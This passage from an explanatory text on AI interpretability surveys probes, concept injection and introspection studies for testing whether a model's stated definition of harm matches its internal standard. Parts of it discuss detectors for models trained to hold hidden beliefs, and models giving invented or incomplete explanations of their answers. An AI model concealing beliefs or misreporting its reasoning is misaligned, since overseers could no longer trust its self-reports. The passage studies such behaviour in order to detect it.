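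P(harmful) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for one message, μ is the average of these lists across the training examples, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. As in the regression on the shoppers' choices, the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability, and training adjusts the weights to fit the labels.

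Suppose a layer had only three activations. If h − μ is (1, −0.5, 0.2) and w is (2, 1, −1), the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the probe gives a 79% probability that the message is harmful. Researchers call w a direction because moving the activations along it raises this probability fastest.

The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to identify harmful messages from activations that only record the words. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough, the model has probably done more of the computation needed to identify them.

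The tester keeps some of the clear examples out of training to check that the probe works on new messages. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful message a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every harmless message above every harmful one scores 0.

### Three verdicts on each case

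Next, the tester collects three verdicts on each boundary case. A reader who hasn't seen the other verdicts applies the model's stated definition, the model classifies the case in a new conversation, and the probe classifies it from the activations. Suppose she does this for 100 cases:

| Pattern | Cases | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 50 | The definition describes the model's standard | The cases were too easy, or all three verdicts share a mistake |
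| Only the definition differs | 24 | The model misdescribes its standard | The definition is vague, or the reader misapplied it |
| Only the probe differs | 20 | The probe reads something other than the concept | The probe's cut-off is in the wrong place, or the model computes a standard that it doesn't use here |
| Only the model's answer differs | 6 | The model computes the concept it defined but doesn't use it to answer | The answer was a random error, or depended on the wording of the question |

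The definition contradicts the model's answers in 30 cases (24 + 6). These contradictions are the most direct evidence that the self-report is wrong, and the tester could have found them without a probe. The probe may help explain the error. It agrees with the model's answers in 24 of the cases, and if most of those are courteous frauds, the model probably lacks a standard that covers them, even if its definition includes one.

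The six cases in which only the answer differs are no evidence that the model has knowledge that its answers don't reflect. The definition contradicts the answers in 30% of cases and the probe contradicts them in 26% (20 + 6). If these contradictions were unrelated, both would occur together by coincidence in about 8 cases out of 100 (0.30 × 0.26 = 0.078). The tester found only six, whereas twenty would have been evidence of hidden knowledge.

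The 50 unanimous cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, since three coin flips would all match in about 25 cases out of 100. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model drew its definition from its activations. Researchers can test that only by changing the activations.

The probe and the answer may not be independent either. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe at the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and followed its readings after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with the answer the model kept. If a probe only picks up the answer the model is about to give, its agreement with that answer gives the tester no new information. She can reduce this risk by reading the activations at the message, before the model reaches the question.

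No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored a model's own definition against a probe on the same boundary cases. The closest work compares probes with models' answers and shows how reliable the probes are. Most of it concerns truth, where the correct answers are known.

### Truth probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that probes could tell true statements from false ones, even on topics the probes had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained each probe on all but one of a set of topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested it on the topic left out. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, which suggested that the probes had learned something that applied across topics.

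They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Probes that had classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly got 37–41% of the negated versions right. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training examples raised this to only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, to which the probe assigns probabilities p₊ and p₋, and trains the probe to minimise

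(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. A perfect truth probe would score zero, but so would a probe that gave a probability of 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. At the last layer, the trained probes gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. Their accuracy on truth was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible accuracy for this method. Burns and colleagues often reported more than 80%, though with other models and longer texts.

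A probe can learn the wrong concept in the same way the screening model did. On a set of simple facts, "true" gives the same labels as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks", so a tester needs boundary cases for both the probe and the model.

Later researchers disagreed about how serious the failure was. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two directions in a model's activations. One tracks truth whether or not a sentence contains "not", and the other reverses when it does. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that success on negations depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar.

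Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer explains much of the failure. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", ranking nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

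A tester who chose layer 4 because its probe did well on clear examples would therefore have chosen a probe that gets negation backwards. The two directions in *Truth is Universal* may also reflect a temporary stage in the model's processing. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the other.

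Even in later layers, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a form the first probe couldn't detect.

The truth direction also depended on the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction was often almost at right angles to the one found without the question. A tester should therefore train her probe with the same prompt she will use for the boundary cases. Poulis and colleagues studied only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers.

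### When the probe and the answers disagree

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made that comparison for six families of open-weight models. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to act as an assistant. Laubrock trained probes on negated statements about cities and countries, and asked each model whether the statements were true.

In all six base models, the probes separated true from false statements perfectly. The models' answers often separated them much less well. The table gives the AUROC for how strongly each model leaned towards answering "True", converted from Laubrock's measure of sensitivity.

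| Model | Base model's answers | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two permitted answers, so their scores are less reliable. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. Counting only their answers would show this bias but miss that Apertus leaned more towards "True" for false statements than for true ones.

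On statements without negation about various facts, the answers were nearly as good as the probes. For the OLMo 2 base model, the AUROC was 0.90 for the answers and 0.94 for the probe. The large gap was therefore specific to negation. A reader who applied an ordinary definition of truth to the negated statements would agree with the probe rather than with the model's answers.

The tester's conclusion depends on which statements she uses to train the probe. Laubrock also trained probes on simple statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, their AUROC was only 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. For Apertus, this probe would tend to agree with the model's reversed answers and disagree with its definition, so the tester would conclude that the definition was wrong. With a probe trained on negated statements, she would conclude that the answers were wrong.

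The two probes measure different things. A probe trained on negated statements with correct labels shows that the activations contain the information needed to judge those statements, but not that this information is the model's own standard. A probe trained on simple statements picks up whatever separates the true ones from the false ones, which in these base models seems to have been whether the city and country belong together. Laubrock suggests that the models' answers may also have depended on whether the city and country matched, but didn't check this statement by statement. This explanation fits Apertus better than OLMo 2, whose answers leaned in the correct direction.

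To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied activations from a further-trained version of each model into the base model, about halfway through the network. Copying them only at the positions after the statement raised the AUROC of Apertus's answers from 0.27 to 1.00. So by that depth in the network, the difference lay mostly in what the model had carried forward from the statement towards its answer. But the copying replaced the entire activation at each of those positions, so it doesn't show that the model relied on the probe's direction.

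Further training can also make answers worse. Laubrock tested whether the same models could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The probes did this well, but the models' answers often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. On average, the answers became less accurate after the training that turned base models into assistants. In a pilot test with commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively. "Written by an AI" is very easy to define, so a good definition would have been a poor guide to the models' verdicts.

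Laubrock then added 2,000 labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed on chat messages, where they matched the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news. The model had apparently learned a rule that worked for news but failed on chat messages, even though every label was correct.

### Checking the probe itself

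Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions, proposed by the philosopher Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. To show why use matters, they imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and all their information comes from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe can classify accurately using information that the model doesn't use in its own classifications.

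A probe may have memorised its training examples instead of learning the concept. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained each probe, which had 2,049 parameters, on only 64 examples. A probe of that size can fit almost any set of labels, so its accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that it learned the concept.

Researchers use control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score memorising could explain. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for single words. Researchers give every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be A and "rain" always B, and train a second probe, the control probe, to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising words. Selectivity is the real probe's score on new text minus the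 control probe's score. If the real probe scores 90% and the control probe 85%, the selectivity is 5 points, and memorising could explain most of the result. If the control probe scores 55%, memorising explains much less.

A probe that detects violent words would pass this test easily, because violent words are a real pattern in the examples. A comparison with the raw text is more likely to expose such a probe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a network has learned a representation only if an equally simple function can't read the same thing from the raw input. The tester can train a classifier on word counts alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success doesn't show that the model has learned anything about harm. Laubrock's German texts had this problem, because classifiers that used only short sequences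 of words also separated human from AI writing well.

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to a length of 1. If the activations are (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), removing the direction leaves (0, 4). The tester then checks whether the model's verdicts change. She should also remove a few random directions for comparison, because any damage to the activations might change some verdicts.

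A probe can miss what a model uses to produce its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network affected probes for concepts including toxicity and truthfulness, and which parts affected the model's output. Disabling parts that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed the output. When the researchers instead disabled parts that mattered only to the output, the output changed every time and the probe's score barely moved. They had selected parts that mattered to one and not the other, so the results don't show how often probes miss what a model uses.

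The tester has to measure how removing a direction changes the model's verdicts, because a change in the probe's verdicts doesn't show whether the model uses that direction. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) removed features related to word meanings and measured how the probe's verdicts changed. They point out that this doesn't measure the effect on the model's output. They also found that one relation, between a word and a more general one such as "dog" and "animal", was hard to suppress because the model encoded it redundantly. So if removing a direction leaves the model's verdicts unchanged, the model may not use that direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

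The remaining test is to try the probe on new kinds of data, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with negation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers, had people review them, and tested eight published probes on them. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is fairer because a probe can otherwise score well by detecting the character. The researchers recommend training probes on examples in which truth doesn't coincide with other features.

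Another option is to check whether a probe's verdicts are consistent with each other. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), researchers put an affirmed or negated premise before a statement and measured how the probe's verdict on the statement changed. They argue that a probe with inconsistent verdicts hasn't revealed what the model judges to be true.

When a probe contradicts a model's stated definition, that is weak evidence that the model is hiding its real standard rather than failing to identify it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors could catch concealment in 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations worked better in more capable models when the models lied on instruction, but they were much less accurate on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that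 current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Hate speech

A probe for truth is easier to judge than one for hate speech, because simple facts have known answers, while people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee asked in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (2026) whether models' activations separate hate speech from other text at all.

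They gave two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large, 100 sentences of each kind and averaged the final layer's activations over each sentence. They then divided the average distance between sentences of different kinds by the average distance between sentences of the same kind. A ratio of 1 means that sentences of different kinds are, on average, no further apart than sentences of the same kind.

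| Kinds of sentence | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The researchers also compared how the activations were spread within each kind. The difference for hate speech was about a third as large as for the academic subjects, and in BERT-large it could easily have been due to chance. Adding an instruction to classify each tweet as hate speech or not didn't restore the separation. Ponde and colleagues suggest that a classifier may have to learn the boundary for itself, because it isn't already clear in the activations.

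But the activations can encode whether a tweet is hateful even when the ratio is close to 1. GPT-OSS-20B's final layer has 2,880 activations. Suppose that each has a standard deviation of 1 within both kinds of tweet, and that hateful tweets average 4 points higher on only one of them. The typical squared distance between two tweets of the same kind is 2 × 2,880 = 5,760. For tweets of different kinds, it is 5,760 + 4² = 5,776. The ratio is √(5,776 / 5,760), or about 1.001, yet a probe that read only that activation would classify about 98% of the tweets correctly. Ponde and colleagues didn't train a probe, so their result can't rule out that one would have worked. They also looked only at the final layer, and acknowledge that earlier layers may contain structure they missed.

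The comparison between subjects is also uneven. Sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare differ in topic, vocabulary and style, while all the tweets were about the 2020 US election. The low ratio for hate speech may therefore reflect the shared topic more than how contested the concept is. A better control would be an uncontested distinction among the same tweets, such as whether each supports Biden or Trump.

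The labels are another reason for doubt, because the researchers combined annotations for hate speech and offensive language. One tweet in their hate speech group reads "Worship of dictator trump", which doesn't attack anyone for their religion, ethnicity or gender. Under a narrow definition quoted in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), profanity and insults don't count as hate speech unless they target an identity group. A model that followed this definition would not be expected to separate the tweets as the labels do.

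Differences between definitions can help a tester find better boundary cases. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes two that differ by one clause. The first covers any content that conveys malevolent intentions towards a group or an individual. The second adds that the content must be motivated by inherent characteristics attributed to the group, so a vulgar insult about someone's parking fits only the first.

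Suppose a model gives the narrower definition, and the tester shows it the same insult and a polite essay arguing that an ethnic group is inferior. By the model's definition, only the essay is hate speech. If both the model and the probe flag the insult but not the essay, they may both be responding to vulgar language. The tester could check whether the activations also contain the narrower concept by training another probe on examples that include vulgar but harmless messages and polite but hateful ones, then testing it on new cases of both kinds.

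### Harm among other moral concepts

Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral concepts is only indirectly relevant to this comparison, because it used base models and didn't compare its probes with stated definitions. It trained six probes, each to distinguish sentences about a different moral category, such as harm, unfairness or betrayal, from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

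The directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of concepts unrelated to morality. So a probe trained to separate harmful sentences from neutral ones may partly detect moral content in general. It may also partly detect emotionally charged content, which Reblitz-Richardson does not rule out.

This could mislead the tester of the screening model. If her probe flagged a message about a student who cheated on a quiz that didn't count, she might conclude that the model's concept of harm included cheating. But the probe might only be responding to what harm and cheating have in common. She could make this less likely by including messages about unfair or disloyal acts that harm no one among the harmless training examples, so that the probe has to learn to distinguish harm from other wrongdoing.

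## Concepts inserted into a model's activations

To test whether a model's self-report depends on its activations, researchers change the activations, rather than only reading them with a probe, and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models using concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a model as it runs. The model is then asked whether it notices anything.

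### Planting a thought

To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to answer. Subtracting the average activations for other words removed whatever all these prompts had in common. The result is a concept vector, v, which Lindsey then added to the model's activations, h, while it handled a different prompt:

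v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + αv

Here a(bread) is the list of activations recorded for "bread", and α is the injection strength. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (3, 1, 2) for "bread" and averaged (1, 1, 3) for other words. The vector would be (2, 0, −1), and injecting it at strength 2 would add (4, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey injected the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer. The timing matters because a strong enough vector makes a model talk about the vector's concept whatever the question is.

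Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own output. It must also have registered the state internally before describing it. A model that researchers have pushed towards the word "love" would fail this last condition if it said "I am thinking about love" only because "love" had become the most likely way to end the sentence.

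The yes-or-no question is meant to rule out this last possibility, since a tendency to say "bread" doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence that the model registered its state. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

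### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The study also covered "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, and some base models.

| Models | Injected concept noticed and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% of trials | None in 100 trials |
| Seven other released models | Less often | None in 100 trials |
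| Helpful-only versions | Clearly more often than false alarms in three models | Sometimes frequent |
| Base models | No more often than false alarms | Fairly frequent |

Lucky guesses can't explain the 20% success rate, because the Opus models never claimed to detect a concept when none had been inserted, and they could have guessed any word. But Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength, and 20% is the rate for the best one, so it may slightly overstate the models' ability.

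Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected concepts when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey calculated each vector at the layer where he injected it, so this peak may partly reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly. When the injection was in later layers, the model sometimes denied noticing anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" unprompted and changed its answer. This counts as a failure because the model could have worked out the new answer from what it had written.

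Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually missed weaker injections, and with stronger ones, the injected concept dominated its answers. For example, after a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the wording of a report that denied its presence. Similarly, violent words could influence everything the screening model writes about harm without appearing in its definition of harm.

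The results also depended on telling the model about injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### A real cause and an invented reason

In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations that came before the reply, the model apologised less often and sometimes said it had meant to say the word.

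Injecting the concept after the reply did not have the same effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. But in the examples Lindsey shows, the model also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. A single self-report can therefore contain both a claim that depends on the model's internal state and one that the model invented.

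This effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network and absent at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of introspection rely on different mechanisms. A model's success at one kind is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at another, such as describing a standard for harm.

### Noticing something without knowing what

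*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. The table gives the range of results from the worst layer to the best, excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
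| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Llama did best on both measures at the same layer, where it named the right concept in about four out of ten detections. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The others tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but have no reliable access to what it was. If they had such access, their wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept, such as "boat" for "oceans". However, the model that graded the answers was instructed to be extremely lenient, so it may have marked near misses as correct. That would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses even if the models had reliable access.

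Three further experiments give better evidence that noticing and naming are separate. In one, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation before asking the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its rate of noticing by at most 11.4 points.

In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen noticed the injection about as often, but for injections at layer 50 or later, it mentioned the right concept much less often. The continuing injection seems to have been supplying the word. At layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference, so some information about the concept must have remained in what the model had already computed. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can steer the model towards a word without the model recognising it.

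The last experiment measured how soon each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35.

A tester needs to know which concept a model uses, so it is of little help to her if the model can only tell that something disturbed it. If the screening model worked like Qwen, it might correctly report that something had influenced its verdict and then name whichever concept sounded most plausible, such as the risk to someone's wellbeing. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own judgments.

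Claude may be better at naming concepts. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which a model is unlikely to guess by default. But Lindsey kept injecting the vector while the model answered, so the vector may have directly caused the model to say the word.

### Does injection just produce more yeses?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about 14 open-weight models, argues that counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes". Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3 on every question. If the log-odds start at −10, the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. If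 they start at −1, the chance rises from 27% to 88%.

The post therefore compares log-odds directly. Averaged over the models, injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by about the same amount for "Did you detect an injected thought?" as for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" It also tended to push answers towards "no" on questions where the answer is obviously "yes". The author attributes this to injection making models less sure of whatever they would have answered. But results varied widely between models. In the smallest Qwen model, the log-odds shift towards "yes" was 4.14 greater for the detection question than for the factual questions, and in a larger Qwen model it was 2.83 smaller.

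Lederman and Mahowald found the opposite effect on simple factual questions, where injection made "yes" less likely in the middle layers of their two models. They found more bias toward "yes" on questions that resembled the original prompt. In one setting, the injected Qwen model answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the other layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself than in any control, so bias probably explains much of the effect but not all of it.

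Models may also detect more than they report. Even when Qwen and Llama answered "no", the odds of "yes" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. According to Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues (2026) added a single learned vector to Gemma-3-27B and increased its reports of detection by about 75% on new concepts. A model's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about it.

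*Introspection or entropy?* also tests whether models can recognize which concept was injected, which is closer to what a tester needs. The prompt asked about a thought of "oceans", while the injected concept was either "oceans" or something unrelated, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concept matched. However, the models had to answer in one word, and Qwen needed dozens of words to name a concept correctly in some settings, so longer answers might have revealed more.

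### Tampering or an odd prompt?

Singh and colleagues asked whether models can tell an injection from a strange prompt. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. When the models could only answer that there was an injection or that there was nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B performed much as Claude had, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections in response to the gaslight prompt alone.

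The two original options gave a model no correct answer if it noticed the strange prompt, so the researchers added a third, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had reported almost nothing with two options, reported only slightly more with three. None of the models reliably distinguished injection from manipulated text. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be detecting irregularities in general rather than their own internal states in particular.

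The models were sensitive to the wording of the task and often to the order of the options, and a strong preference for one answer can hide an ability. On the other side, Lindsey has some evidence that Claude models don't simply mistake an injected word for text. When he injected a word while they read an unrelated sentence, they could often both copy out the sentence and name the word. But this task is easier than deciding whether a strange impulse came from tampering or from the prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

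Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that involves no injection. Earlier researchers had divided sentences into two groups according to the model's own activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. It did well, which seemed to suggest that it was monitoring its activations. But the sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", so the groups could have reflected ordinary moral judgement. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels that defined the groups, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group.

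In another version, a simple classifier given only the words, before the network had processed them, did about as well as the model. In a similar test on conflicting facts, Gemma-3-27B correctly predicted one set of labels taken from its activations 48% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. A model that correctly reports "harm" in its activations may likewise only be recognising a harmful message. But the shuffled labels are a harsh test, because a model might be able to monitor patterns that it uses but not arbitrary ones.

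### Knowledge that nobody planted

Testers can use grammar to check a model's self-reports about a concept it learned naturally. A language model gives every sentence a probability, and one that has learned English grammar should usually find "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" more probable than "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". A tester can ask the model which sentence is grammatical and compare its answer with these probabilities, which show how the model uses grammar.

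In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared each model's stated judgements with its own probabilities and with those of similar models. If a model's judgements match a similar model's probabilities as well as its own, they may only reflect what both models know about English. Lederman and Mahowald summarise the result as some smaller models failing to introspect about their linguistic knowledge.

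The similar model serves the same purpose as the observers in the job-application experiment, but it is a stricter comparison because it shares most of the first model's knowledge. Only sentences on which the two models differ can reveal self-knowledge. Probabilities are an imperfect measure of grammar, though, because an ungrammatical sentence about an everyday event can be more probable than a grammatical one about something bizarre. A stated judgement can therefore differ from the probabilities and still be right.

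Models seem to do better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, things like the fifth word of an answer they had yet to write, or what they would choose in a moral dilemma after thinking it over. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But as with the borrowed explanations, the other models had not studied the answers of the models they were predicting. A model might also predict its verdict on the surgeon's notes without being able to say what standard the verdict follows.

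### Which concepts a model can put into words

Part of the problem may be that a model can talk about only some of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) compare this to how people can describe a plan they are making but not how they keep their balance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a similar example of a person who can describe a mental image but not the circuits that adjust her posture.

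The team uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures how each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. For example, if a pattern of activations tends to make the word "France" more likely later on, the model is poised to talk about France. The researchers call the full set of these patterns the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place it in a band of intermediate layers.

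Most of what the model does does not involve the J-space. When the team prevented Claude from using it, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. A screening rule might therefore operate entirely outside the J-space, and the model could then apply the rule without being able to report it. This would fit the earlier finding that models described their planted preferences badly when training had stored them in later layers.

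A tester could use the lens while the screening model reads the surgeon's notes. If "violence" appeared in the J-space and "wellbeing" didn't, the model would have had the information to give a more accurate definition than it did. But the model might represent violence without using it in the verdict. The lens may also miss concepts that have no common name, since it finds concepts through their effect on words.

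### Does the report depend on this concept in particular?

Almost any large change to a model's activations can change what it writes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore proposes comparing each intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the concept in question. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

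Here Δ is the change in the model's output, I_C is the intervention on the concept, and I₀ is the control.

Eftekharizadeh developed this standard by studying how four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters explained their answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three of the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Yet when the models explained their answers, three of them credited the expert at most 1.8% of the time, and the other did so 6.4% of the time.

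The explanations might still have drawn on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and removed them. This changed how the explanation began by a small but measurable amount, and by more than removing a random direction with similar statistical properties did. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the expert had named. Comparing against the random direction alone would not have shown this.

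The size of each change also matters. Eftekharizadeh reports that a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but warns that the intervention had changed its activations about 3 times as much as one control and 12 times as much as the other. A failed test means that the experiment didn't establish the dependence, which may still exist.

Suppose a tester applies this to the screening model by injecting "violence" while it defines harm. Normally 5 of 100 definitions mention violence, but with the injection 30 do. She then injects control vectors of the same size, built the same way but from randomly mixed words, and 15 definitions mention violence. The controls account for 10 of the 25 extra mentions, so only the other 15 depend on the specific concept of violence. She should also stop each injection before the model starts writing, because otherwise the vector could put the word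 directly into the answer.

### From a planted concept to a definition

Concept injection can show that a model's report depends on a concept a researcher planted, but not that the model accurately defines a concept it learned naturally. The researcher knows which concept is present, but not necessarily which cases it covers. Even if a model correctly answered "harm" every time someone injected the vector for harm, that wouldn't show whether its concept of harm covers the letter to the widow.

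The way researchers build the vector adds to the difficulty. A vector for harm made with the prompt "Tell me about harm." captures the model's activations as it prepares to discuss harm. Those activations may belong to the computation that produces its textbook definition of harm, which may differ from the computation it uses to judge whether a message is harmful. Injection is also artificial, as Lindsey stresses. A model that reports a strong, unexpected pattern may still miss the weaker activity behind an ordinary verdict.

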